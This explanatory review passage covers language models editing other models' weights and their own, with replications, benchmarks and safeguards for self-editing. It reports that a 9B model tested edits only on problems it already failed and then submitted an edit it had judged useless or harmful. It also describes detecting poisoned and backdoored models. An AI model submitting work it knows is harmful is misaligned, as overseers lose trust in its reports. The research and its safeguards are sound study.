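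Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that each budget had only one run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The drop from 49.0% to 39.9% could be due to chance in one search rather than the size of the budget. Maier also notes that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with easier ways of stopping loops, such as other decoding settings.

### Turning thinking off instead

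A GitHub user, carlostoledo1891, made that comparison a day after the post appeared. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the user first repeated the original test on the unedited model, which scored 7.2%, with 93.1% of answers hitting the token limit. The user then turned off the model's thinking mode and used the sampling settings Qwen recommends for non-thinking mode. With the same token limit, the unedited model scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how one counts the answers, and only 6 of 2,000 answers (0.3%) hit the limit.

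A coarse setting recovered about as much accuracy as the weight edit, and its effect was easier to predict. Qwen's model card includes a warning about loops in thinking mode and lists the mode as off by default, so a user could have predicted that switching it off would help. Astra needed hours of trials to find an edit that worked.

This does not show that changing a sampling setting alone would have been enough. The user changed the thinking mode and the sampling settings together, and the mode probably accounted for most of the effect. In the original test, a presence penalty of 1.5 had already failed to stop the model from looping. Takehi and colleagues had also run thinking mode at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the model card's recommended 1.0, and the user's test did not isolate the effect of changing it. The result also depends on the token limit. At 8,000 tokens, the unedited model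 scored only 30.0% with thinking off.

Jonathan Coletti tested the edit together with the thinking switch, and Novaknown reports the results. The edited model scored 50.2% with thinking on and 43.6% with thinking off, while the unedited model scored 45.8% with thinking off. The edit gives a slight advantage with thinking on but lowers the score by about 2 points with thinking off. With thinking off, the same replication also found losses of 1.4 points on school mathematics and 1.7 on IFEval, although the edit had produced a large, unplanned improvement on IFEval with thinking on. The edit can therefore help or harm instruction following depending on the thinking setting, which the editor did not control.

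### Smaller repairs and fixed vectors

Barry noticed that most of Astra's search amounted to solving a standard optimisation problem. The change to each layer is a rank-one edit, $u$ times a row $v$ with one number per neuron, so it adds $(v \cdot h)\,u$ when the neuron activations are $h$. Barry recorded activations from looping and productive passages and looked for the $v$ with the smallest total size that satisfied

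$$v \cdot h \le -\delta \;\text{ on looping tokens}, \qquad |v \cdot h| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ on productive tokens}$$

The edit should push looping tokens away from $u$ by at least $\delta$ and move productive ones by no more than $\varepsilon$. No $v$ satisfied every constraint, so the program penalised each violation. With Astra's direction and layers, it found an edit of 16,291 weights that scored 51.7% on MATH-500, while Astra's own edit scored 50.9% in the same tests. With a direction that Barry computed using a simple repetition detector, the program's edit scored 47.8%. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) similarly replaces the language model with an optimisation method that uses only forward passes through the network.

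These constraints specify in advance what the edit should do to the recorded activations. A developer can check whether the edit meets them without generating any text, but still has to measure its effect on accuracy.

Syed used ordinary gradient training but restricted it to very few weights. The model trained on its own correct answers, which it had written with thinking off and which were then put into the thinking format. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4% on MATH-500 in thinking mode. Training the 140 weights with the largest gradients raised this to 39.0%. Training 1,398 weights gave 42.9%, and training 139,750 gave 45.5%. A low-rank adapter that changed 409 million weights gave 41.0%, so training more than 140 weights helped comparatively little.

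The small edits worked in an unexpected way. Many of the weights they changed sit in four columns of attention output matrices in the first three layers, and the activations that feed those columns hardly vary. One of them has a mean of −2.69 and a standard deviation of only 0.07. If an activation stays near its mean $\mu_c$, changing its column by $\Delta_c$ adds nearly the same vector at every token. For all the edited columns in one layer, this vector is

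$$b = \sum_c \mu_c\,\Delta_c$$

Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms in these layers, so training had created one. To check this, Syed trained only the four columns, computed the three vectors (one per layer) and added them to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model with the added vectors scored 45.8%, the edited model 42.7% and the unedited model 11.5%. The edit to stored weights amounted to a set of constant steering vectors, though the model finished somewhat fewer answers with the vectors than with the edit.

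The effect of Astra's edit depends on the input. The 64 neurons it edits in each layer write 40–56% more along the loop direction in looping text than in text that finishes normally, so reversing their contribution has more effect when the model is stuck in a loop.

A developer could not have predicted the effect of the 1,398-weight edit by testing its parts separately. Syed split the edit into the weights inside the four columns and those outside them. With either part alone, the model finished about 65 of 500 answers, and with both it finished 342.

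Syed also combined edits and tested them with the original sampling settings and 32,768-token limit. An answer counts as correct in the table only if the model also finished it.

| Repair | Weights edited | Correct | Hit the token limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 131,072 | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Syed's small edit | 1,398 | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Syed's large edit | 139,750 | 45.6% | 16.2% | 7,501 |
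| Large edit at half strength | 139,750 | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
| Astra's edit and the large edit | 270,764 | 49.7% | 0.5% | 4,382 |
| Astra's edit and the large edit at half strength | 270,764 | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

Adding the large edit at full strength made Astra's edit slightly worse, while adding it at half strength gave the best score. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and that a weak constant push makes the model stop when it is done. This explanation is plausible, but Syed proposed it after seeing the result. In an earlier test with 4,096 tokens, Syed had combined Astra's edit with the small edit and found no benefit.

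Which single repair is better also depends on the token limit. At 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scores 6.7% and Syed's small edit scores 39.5%. Astra's edit overtakes Syed's only somewhere between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The repairs also differ in their side effects. On a set of 164 programming problems, the unedited model finished its thinking on 61. Astra's edit raised this to 105, and Syed's large edit lowered it to 36. Both edits stop loops in mathematics, so one could not have predicted their opposite effects on code from that alone.

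### Sixteen searches

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, tested how far the method extends beyond this one fault. Astra ran 16 searches on Qwen3.5-0.8B and the larger Qwen3.5-9B, covering seven benchmarks. Each search allowed 50 forward passes and up to 300 Python analyses. Astra could see only development questions, and it could submit the original weights if no edit was convincing.

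Three of the searches used the same model and the same target, mathematics on the 0.8B model. All three ended with an edit to the second MLP matrix in layer 23, the last layer, but their results were very different.

| Search | Form of the edit | Values changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One column | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| Second | Rank-one edit of the matrix | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
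| Third | Rank-one edit of the matrix | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

The smallest edit produced the largest gain, while the second search changed about a thousand times as many values for a sixth of that gain. These counts are an imperfect measure of an edit's size, because they depend partly on the edit's strength and on the number format. Astra computed changes to nearly all of the matrix's 3.67 million values in both the second and third searches, but rounding to the model's 16-bit weight format erased the smallest changes.

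The one-column edit has a fairly clear rationale, since it should make words of hesitation less likely when neuron 507's activation is positive. Astra averaged the output vectors for words such as "Wait", "However" and "Maybe", subtracted the average for words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and subtracted the result from that neuron's column. The edited model gave 20 correct answers out of 48, compared with 6 for the unedited model and none for a model edited in the reverse direction.

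Finding the right neuron and strength still took trial and error. Astra's first attempt to redirect a neuron in that layer, neuron 40, cut the correct answers from 6 to 1. With the full token limit, strengths of 0, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 on neuron 507 gave 7, 22, 25, 28, 21 and 18 correct answers out of 48. The best strength was 1, in the middle of the range, and the rationale gave no basis for predicting that value.

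### Development gains that vanish

The next table shows the best gain during each of Astra's searches and the gain on the held-out test, in percentage points. An asterisk marks cases where Astra rejected the edit and submitted the original weights.

| Benchmark | 0.8B, development | 0.8B, held-out | 9B, development | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +43.75 | +29.45 | +29.69 | −0.35* |
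| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | +13.67 | +4.42 | +6.25 | +1.01* |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | +17.19 | +0.24* | +6.82 | −1.11* |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | +7.94 | +0.90* | +4.63 | −0.74* |
| IFEval (instructions) | +43.75 | +36.72 | +13.89 | +1.85 |
| SciBench (science calculations) | +29.76 | +17.11 | +12.50 | +3.03 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | +38.89 | 0.00 | +16.67 | +1.54 |

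The development gains average 20.4 points and the held-out gains average 6.7. The rank correlation between them is about 0.5, so the development gains partly predict which edits will work best but greatly overestimate how well they will work.

Luck explains part of the shrinkage, since each development figure is the best Astra saw over many small batches. Differences between the two evaluations explain some of the rest. The unedited 9B model scored 54.69% on the development batch used to measure its mathematics gain. It scored 97.70% on the held-out test, so no edit could have gained more than 2.3 points there. The development batch was probably harder or had a lower token limit, since Astra chose both the questions and the limit.

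More careful testing gave much better predictions. After choosing the neuron 507 edit, Astra checked it on six fresh sets totaling 1,152 questions, and accuracy rose from 10.9% to 42.0%. This 31-point gain was close to the 29.45-point gain on the held-out test, while the best small batch had shown a gain of 43.75 points. In the medical search on the 0.8B model, one candidate gained 17 points on 64 answers and then 6 on 128 fresh ones. A second candidate left far fewer answers unfinished in a batch of 3,072 but lost 0.65 points of accuracy.

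Once it had test results, Astra was fairly good at recognising edits that would not help. It kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches, and when Hu and colleagues tested the rejected edits, none moved the held-out score by much more than a point in either direction. However, Astra kept the programming edit for the 0.8B model, which left the held-out score at zero.

### Effects on other tasks

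Hu and colleagues also tested four of the edited models on tasks the edits were not made for. The mathematics edit to neuron 507 raised the 0.8B model's score by 3.03 points on GPQA Diamond, 12.18 on IFEval and 20.10 on SciBench, and left its SciCode score unchanged. The IFEval edit raised the mathematics score by about 13 points but the SciBench score by less than 2.

On SciBench, the mathematics edit scored 21.5%, while the edit Astra made for SciBench scored 18.5%. On the 9B model, the IFEval and SciBench edits each scored slightly higher on the other's benchmark than the edit made for that benchmark, but these differences are under half a point and may be noise. Still, an edit's intended task is evidently a poor predictor of where it will help most.

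Takehi and colleagues' edit raised the MATH-500 score by 40 points and the IFEval score by 41. The neuron 507 edit, meant to curb the same kind of endless doubt, raised the mathematics score by 29 points but the IFEval score by only 12. If an edit reduces loops in mathematics, it can therefore be expected to improve instruction following, but the size of that gain can't be predicted from this alone.

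### What the editor understands

A language model that understood a network could predict the effects of an edit before trying it, while one that found the edit by trial and error would have evidence only about what it had tested. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Takehi and colleagues blur this distinction. In some of their experiments Astra worked from raw numbers alone, but to repair Qwen it wrote Python programs and ran Qwen repeatedly.

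The best evidence of real foresight comes from a much smaller network, which controlled a simulated car that had to back up before jumping a ramp. The network had failed in all 256 trials. After Astra edited its weights once, without tools, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test trials. Maier considers the measurement solid, but it covers one task and one edit.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated several of the other experiments over three days. Their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, confirms that Astra can write a working network for the video game Breakout in a single reply. Such a network is easy to predict. Two language models translated its weights back into Python code without running the network, and the code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. But Astra had designed the network as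 a set of explicit rules, which training does not produce.

The models extracted much less information from trained networks. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each identified the game that a network plays in 12 out of 12 cases, but they relied mostly on the first layer, where a person can see the same layout in a simple heat map. On three new games, Astra recovered where things were on the board but missed most of the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it incorrectly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it.

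Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could identify language models that someone had tampered with. It identified a model poisoned throughout its training in 10 of 10 runs and a malicious adapter in 23 of 32. It never found the phrase that triggers the bad behaviour or described that behaviour. A developer could therefore use Astra to detect tampering, but not to predict what the model will do.

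*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* found a similar gap in tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on small image classifiers. From the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, the model correctly identified two groups of outputs, vehicles and animals. When the experimenter reordered the outputs, the model's arithmetic was sound and it still found the two groups, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it relied on the CIFAR-10 class order it remembered. These tests covered only reading weights, so an editor with tools and test runs could do better.

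*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five language models on up to 42 tasks that include reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks. The score multiplies the improvement on the task by penalties for damage, edit size and computation used. The damage factor is $e^{-2.23D}$, where $D$ is the loss on held-out tests of other abilities, and gains on some of these abilities cannot offset losses on others. A 10% loss lowers the score by a fifth.

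Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.83 for writing networks from scratch and 0.40 for repairs. No model's repair of a language model came close to one fitted by gradients. The scores are lower bounds, because runs that the benchmark's automatic checks flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them.

One group of tasks tests whether a model can predict if a repair is possible. Some of the requested repairs are impossible because the network never learned the skill, and others are possible but hard because something blocks a skill it has. A good editor should decline the first kind and attempt the second. The three Claude models scored about 0.49, which Marasini and colleagues equate with random guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. Current models can't predict from the weights alone whether an edit has any chance of working. Astra recognised several hopeless cases in Hu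 and colleagues' searches, but only after testing its edits.

### Rerunning a program and copying an edit

A developer might hope to find an edit on one network and apply it to others. Copying the changed numbers rarely makes sense for networks trained separately, because a neuron that detects noise in one may do something unrelated in the next. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, keep the procedure instead. Claude Opus 5.5 writes a program $p$ that reads a network's weights $W$ and some information $I$ about the task, such as rules or labelled examples, and computes the new weights:

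$$W' = p(W, I)$$

One program makes an image classifier more robust to noise. It measures how noise shifts the activations, looks for neurons that barely activate on clean images, and rewrites a few of them to detect the shift and subtract it. The program takes new measurements on each network, so it may choose different neurons.

Li and colleagues reran ten such programs on five other classifiers with the same architecture, without calling the language model again. On average, the programs kept between 83% and 110% of the gain they had achieved on the original network. Copying the original weight changes to the other classifiers gave almost no gain. If a program had raised accuracy by 10 points on the first network, a developer could have expected a gain of roughly 8 to 11 points on the next. These gains were far more consistent than the results of Astra's three mathematics searches on a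 single model.

To limit side effects, Li and colleagues' system also kept an edit only if the network lost no more than 20 correct answers on 4,000 clean images, and otherwise left the network unchanged. In a language task, a program changed 257 weights to teach a small transformer to combine a new command, "jump", with words it already knew. The share of correct outputs rose from 0% to 99.8%, and the old commands still worked. Ordinary training on examples generated from the same rules reached 99.6% but changed 152,718 weights.

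The reruns used small image classifiers that differed only in their random training seed, and each program received labelled examples for the network it was editing. It is still unknown whether a program written for one language model would work as well on another.

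## Language models that edit themselves

In *self-editing*, a model chooses or writes changes to its own weights, training data or settings. The changed model may then write the next edit, so a mistake can impair the editor. When GPT-6 Astra edits a small Qwen model, by contrast, a bad edit damages Qwen but leaves Astra unchanged. To foresee the result of a self-edit, a model would have to predict how a slightly different version of itself would behave.

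### Choosing its own training

In the coarsest form of self-editing, the weights change only through ordinary training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data or training settings, and gradient descent then uses them to update the weights.

In one experiment, Zweiger and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B on puzzles from ARC, an abstract reasoning test that gives a few worked examples per puzzle. For each puzzle, the model chose seven settings for training an adapter: four switches for kinds of extra examples, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and whether to count errors on every token or only on the answer. A program then trained the adapter with those settings. The researchers had the model try 15 combinations on each of 11 puzzles, then fine-tuned it on the combinations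 that led to a correct answer. On eight new puzzles, 29 of the model's 40 choices (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the fine-tuning. Without an adapter, the model solved none of these puzzles.

The model showed modest foresight in those 29 successes, because it chose each combination before anyone had trained with it. But the test was easy, because Zweiger and colleagues had picked eight puzzles that the same hand-tuned combination could solve.

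In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read a passage, wrote a list of its implications, and was trained on both. It then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. To train the model to write better lists, Zweiger and colleagues had it write five for each of 50 passages, then fine-tuned it on the list for each passage that had most improved its answers. They did this twice. The table shows the share of correct answers after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

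| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's lists, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's lists, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After practice, Qwen's lists worked better than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But GPT-4.1 hadn't practiced the task, and the comparison doesn't show whether Qwen's lists suit only Qwen or would teach any model equally well.

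The model learned the skill by trial and error. Each round of practice took 750 short training runs, about six hours on two high-end GPUs. A list that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one, so Zweiger and colleagues always scored lists on the current version.

As the model edited itself to learn one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though the model did not break down completely the way models do after many fact edits. SEAL rewards the model only for what it learns from the new passage, so nothing in its training discourages forgetting.

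### What models can tell about themselves

A model can also set its own sampling parameters. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) adds two small networks to a language model that predict a temperature and a top-p value for each token. Nobody knows the right temperature for a given token, so these networks learn from the quality of the resulting predictions. Ordinary top-p makes this learning difficult because it cuts tokens off abruptly, and a tiny change in the setting usually changes nothing. The method replaces this cutoff with a smooth one that works with gradient descent. According to *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026), other systems choose one temperature for each example. These settings come from training on results, so choosing them doesn't require self-knowledge.

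A model that edits itself would have more information to work with if it could sense its own activations. To test whether models can do this, researchers add a concept's vector to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models sometimes detected the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scores detecting an injection and naming the concept separately. The paper searches for the layer and strength at which Gemma 3 27B most often does both, so results at that setting show the model's best performance.

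Models may also have information about their activations that they don't report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it read the earlier part of a conversation. The model normally denied noticing anything, but its activations contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Reports that depend so heavily on what the model has just read are hard to rely on for self-monitoring.

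Controlling activations is even harder. In *neurofeedback* experiments, a program computes a score from a model's activations, and the model tries to raise or lower that score. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reports that models can control some of their activations this way. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) points out a simpler explanation: a model could learn from the conversation which sentences score well and write more of them, without access to its activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) rules this out by keeping the text fixed and hiding the scoring rule. The remaining effects were small and inconsistent across four models and three datasets.

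Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of statements and learns to report that rate. If the same training lowers the real rate to 50%, the report is out of date. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuned models predicted their own tendency to agree far better than before, but that fine-tuning had also changed the tendency. In another test, fine-tuning made each model more typical, which also improved forecasts based only on the average behaviour of other models. Part of the apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from this change in behaviour.

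A model that picks its own number of training passes, as in SEAL, would also benefit from knowing their effect in advance. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the first part of the loss curve from fine-tuning runs that went over their data several times. From the curve alone, it typically predicted 0.67 times the real fall in loss. When it also had a full description of the run, including the number of passes, it predicted 2.71 times the real fall, and nearly all its explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting. Full descriptions slightly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts of fine-tuning runs.

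*From Data to Behavior* (2026) forecasts unintended behaviour from training data before training begins, using between a tenth and a quarter of the computing time training would take. For one Qwen model, it correctly predicted an increase but put the rate at 23.2%, when the actual rate was 63.4%. A self-editing model could use such a forecast to avoid a dataset, but not to judge how much damage to expect from it.

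### A small model reads its own weights

In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-0.8B much finer control. The model picks one or two weight arrays from a catalogue and receives summary statistics and up to 64 of their values. It then proposes an edit, such as multiplying some values by a constant or adding one to them. A fixed program tests each valid edit on two batches of practice questions and keeps it if the model gets more answers right overall and does no worse on either batch. The edited model then proposes the next edit.

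In the best of many runs, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 11.8% to 61.0%, and to 62.2% in a series of runs that continued from earlier edits. On MATH-500, it rose from 7.0% to 32.2%. One of these runs more than tripled a model's MATH-500 score by changing 16 numbers. Twelve runs that Ling and colleagues had picked in advance gained less, an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

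The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated earlier edits or broke a stated rule. When the catalogue listed the arrays layer by layer, 62% of valid edits fell in layer 0, the first listed, compared with 2.9% when the order was random. The catalogue's order therefore influenced where the model edited itself more than anything it read in its weights.

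The model's explanations were no better. Before making the edit that produced the 61.0% result, it had read that one array's average was −1.979. It multiplied part of another array by that number and claimed that this undid an accidental multiplication by the same number, but undoing one would have required dividing. The explanation for another successful edit was "The cost of one chair is \$11", copied from an answer to a practice question.

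Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. With the catalogue in random order and the same number of valid edits, random search reached 32.8% on GSM8K and self-editing reached 31.9%. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same number of valid edits and reached 13.6% with about 70% more. The model's proposals were therefore somewhat better than chance on the harder test. But Ling and colleagues did not run random search with the ordered catalogue, which produced all the highest scores, so nobody knows how much of the 61.0% came from the model and how much from the catalogue happening to list a useful array first.

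In another control, Ling and colleagues tested whether changing the editor along with the model it edits helps. They kept the editor at its original weights and applied the edits only to the copy that solved problems. The results were about the same on average. Editing did not improve in longer runs either. Over 12 runs of eight further rounds on mathematics, the edits that passed the practice test did not, on average, change accuracy on separate validation questions.

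### Four sizes of one model

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave four sizes of Qwen3.5 better tools. Each model could analyse its weights in Python and make up to 20 requests to run itself. In a *paired test*, the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. The model could withdraw its edit at the end. Its weights stayed fixed throughout a session, so a bad edit could not impair the model while it worked.

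| Session | Code runs that failed | Paired tests | Readings of its activations | Result on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90% | 0 | 0 | No edit |
| 4B | 12% | 17 | 0 | Edit withdrawn |
| 9B | 37% | 18 | 1 | From 47.5% to 0% |
| 27B, first | 25% | 5 | 2 | Edit withdrawn |
| 27B, second | 12% | 15 | 5 | From 57.2% to 58.3% |

The 2B model wrote that it was a text model without weights it could edit. The 4B model tried random changes, and the edited version solved nothing in any test. It kept adding changes until it had altered 240 arrays, then withdrew them all. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any loss. It concluded that its changes had made things worse or done nothing, and submitted them anyway.

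In its second session, the 27B model compared its activations on finished answers with its activations on answers that ran out of tokens. It first edited late layers, where the activations differed most, but this mostly made it worse. It then edited layer 8, removing 5% of the direction between the two kinds of answer from the layer's two output matrices. In its own tests, this rank-one edit raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.6%, a gain of about 7 points. On held-out problems with a longer token limit, the gain was 1.1 points. The model formed a reasonable hypothesis from its measurements, but it needed tests to find a layer where the edit worked, and those tests greatly overstated the benefit.

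Fan and colleagues conclude that models' ability to edit themselves emerges with scale. These sessions differ strikingly, but each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, so some of the pattern could be due to chance.

### One number for 48 layers

Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions with the 27B model under a second protocol. Each session started from the original weights. The model could test up to four edits side by side, and before it submitted one, a program checked the edit on problems that the session could not access. In five of the eight sessions, the model submitted nothing. Three of these ended with no edit worth keeping, and in the other two the model withdrew its edit after the check. The table shows the sessions that reached the check.

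| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Decision | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias +3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submit | +0.5 |
| 2 | Five times one direction's component subtracted in the last layer | +6.6 | Submit | +4.0 |
| 5 | Log decay rate +0.5 in 1 layer | +0.2 | Withdraw | Not tested |
| 6 | Log decay rate −0.5 in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdraw | Not tested |
| 8 | Time-step bias +0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 | Submit | +6.6 |

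The best edit simply added 0.5 to one kind of bias in every linear-attention layer. The bias affects how quickly these layers forget their running summary of earlier text. At each token, a layer's head keeps this share of its memory:

$$\gamma = \exp\left(-e^{A}\,\ln(1 + e^{x+b})\right)$$

Here $A$ is the log decay rate, $b$ is the time-step bias, and $x$ depends on the current token. Adding 0.5 to $b$ speeds up forgetting by at most 65%. A head that used to keep half its memory at some token would now keep between 32% and 50%.

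The lucky GSM8K edit in *Self-WSP* had the opposite effect on forgetting. It added −1.979 to all 16 values of $A$ in the first layer, which slows forgetting there about sevenfold, so a head that kept half its memory would now keep 91%. Both edits reduced the number of answers that never finished. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and layers differ, but an editor evidently can't tell from unfinished answers alone whether to make a model forget faster or more slowly.

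The check was better at predicting which edits would help than how much they would help. Sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the check, but gained 0.5 and 6.6 points respectively on the held-out test. The check used a shorter token limit and had a standard error of about 1.2 points, which may explain some of the difference between its results and the test's.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the latest submitted model "only rises" over the eight sessions. This is weaker evidence of cumulative improvement than it sounds, because only three sessions submitted anything, none of them built on another's edit, and three unrelated results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

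### Five generations

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SelfWrite, a system in which edits accumulate. Qwen3.8-27B answers 500 new problems, studies its right and wrong answers, and then writes eight candidate edits in separate sessions. A program tests each edit on a fixed set of 500 problems that the editor cannot read, and merges the best one into the weights if it improves the score. The merged model writes the next generation of edits.

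Over five generations, accuracy on this selection set rose 2.50 points, from 73.95% to 76.45%, with successive gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.00 points. On 500 other problems not used in the process, accuracy rose 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%.

The difference between 2.50 and 1.45 is what one would expect from choosing edits by their scores. If the measured effect of a useless edit varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of eight useless edits would appear to gain about 1 point. The third generation's 0.10-point gain on the selection set was two more correct answers out of 2,000. The held-out gain of 29 correct answers is more convincing, but Zhang and Li report no confidence interval for it and no comparison with random edits.

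The results don't establish the claim that the editor improves together with the model it edits. A later edit may gain less because the editor has become worse, because the easy improvements are gone, or because the previous score was partly luck. Separating these explanations would require a frozen editor like the one in *Self-WSP*, which did about as well as an editor that changed.

### Dials found by testing

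Some of these models had access to nearly all their weights and got their best results from changes that a person could describe as a dial. One such change shifts forgetting in 48 layers by a single number, and another does so in one layer. Full access was valuable partly because it let the models find dials that nobody had provided.

These results don't show that coarse edits are generally better. The 1.1-point and 6.6-point gains came from different protocols, and the second allowed more comparisons between edits. Within the second protocol, an edit along one direction gained 4.0 points, and its 95% interval of 2.3 to 5.7 overlaps the uniform shift's interval of 5.0 to 8.1. The uniform shift also reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%, a coarse fault that a setting affecting every token could plausibly reduce.

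Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27B model with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median and found a ratio of 1,397 in one matrix, compared with at most 162 in the others it checked. It limited the extreme values in that matrix, but it treated the damage as widespread and did the same in 19 others that needed no repair.

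The full repair raised accuracy to 33.0%. Repairing only the matrix the model had identified would have raised accuracy to 55.0%, close to the original 58.5%. The model diagnosed the main fault correctly but lost much of the benefit by editing too broadly. Although the model had used only text problems, its repair also raised accuracy on image tasks from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

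### Coarse or fine interfaces for self-editing

Giving a model a few coarse controls makes its edits easier to test. An experimenter can try a bias shift at ten strengths and see where it stops helping. A weaker model is also less likely to ruin itself with a bounded setting than with access to every array. But a simple control can still set off a complicated change. SEAL's seven settings, for example, start a training run whose results nobody can forecast in detail. A coarse control on the finished model is therefore easier to test and undo than a coarse choice about training.

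Finer control can repair a fault that no existing setting affects, and it leaves a specific change for people to inspect. Skianis and Likas studied frontier models' edits to weaker models and concluded that writing weights directly "adds legibility, not accuracy". People need to inspect the edit itself, however, because the explanation that comes with it may be about something unrelated.

The three weight-editing systems use different safeguards.

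| | *Self-WSP* | Fan and colleagues, second protocol | Zhang and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts an edit | A fixed rule | The model, after a check | A fixed rule |
| Problems used for the decision | New practice batches each round | Hidden problems, used once per session | The same hidden problems every generation |
| Limit on size | 8 million changed values | None on the number of values | Rank 64 and 10% of each matrix's norm |
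| Next edit starts from | The edited model | The original model | The edited model |

Letting a model withdraw its edits is useful only if its decisions follow the evidence. The 27B model withdrew edits with poor results, but the 9B model submitted one it had judged useless or harmful. A fixed rule that compared the edited and unedited models on fresh problems would have caught that edit easily. It is safer for a program to make the decision, at least until a model has a long record of making it well.

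Hidden tests stop an editor from fitting its edit to the answers, but selecting edits repeatedly on the same hidden problems still requires a separate held-out test. The tests also have to cover more than the behaviour an edit targets. All three systems accept edits for their effect on mathematics, so an edit that made a model less honest or more willing to help with crimes could pass. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that self-editing may introduce behaviour that a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure.

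Capping the size of edits prevents some severe damage. In Skianis and Likas's tests on 7-billion-parameter models, only the large updates did damage, and the random edits in *Self-WSP* that changed the most weights also tended to do the most harm. But edits within a cap still need testing, because changing 16 numbers can more than triple a model's score, and a small change might do comparable harm. Caps and permitted operations also limit which improvements a model can find. SelfWrite allows only low-rank changes to matrices, so its editor could not have made the bias shift that worked best for Fan and colleagues.

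Edits are easiest to reverse when each one starts from the same original model, because a developer can drop one without affecting the others. Once edits accumulate, removing an early one leaves later edits that a model wrote for weights that no longer exist. SelfWrite stores each accepted edit as a program and a set of numbers, which people can inspect and revert. Subtracting an edit may not restore the exact weights because of rounding during the merge, so a developer should also keep a full copy from before each edit. Fan and colleagues recommend testing every self-edited model for safety as well as for its task, and having a person approve it before anyone uses it.
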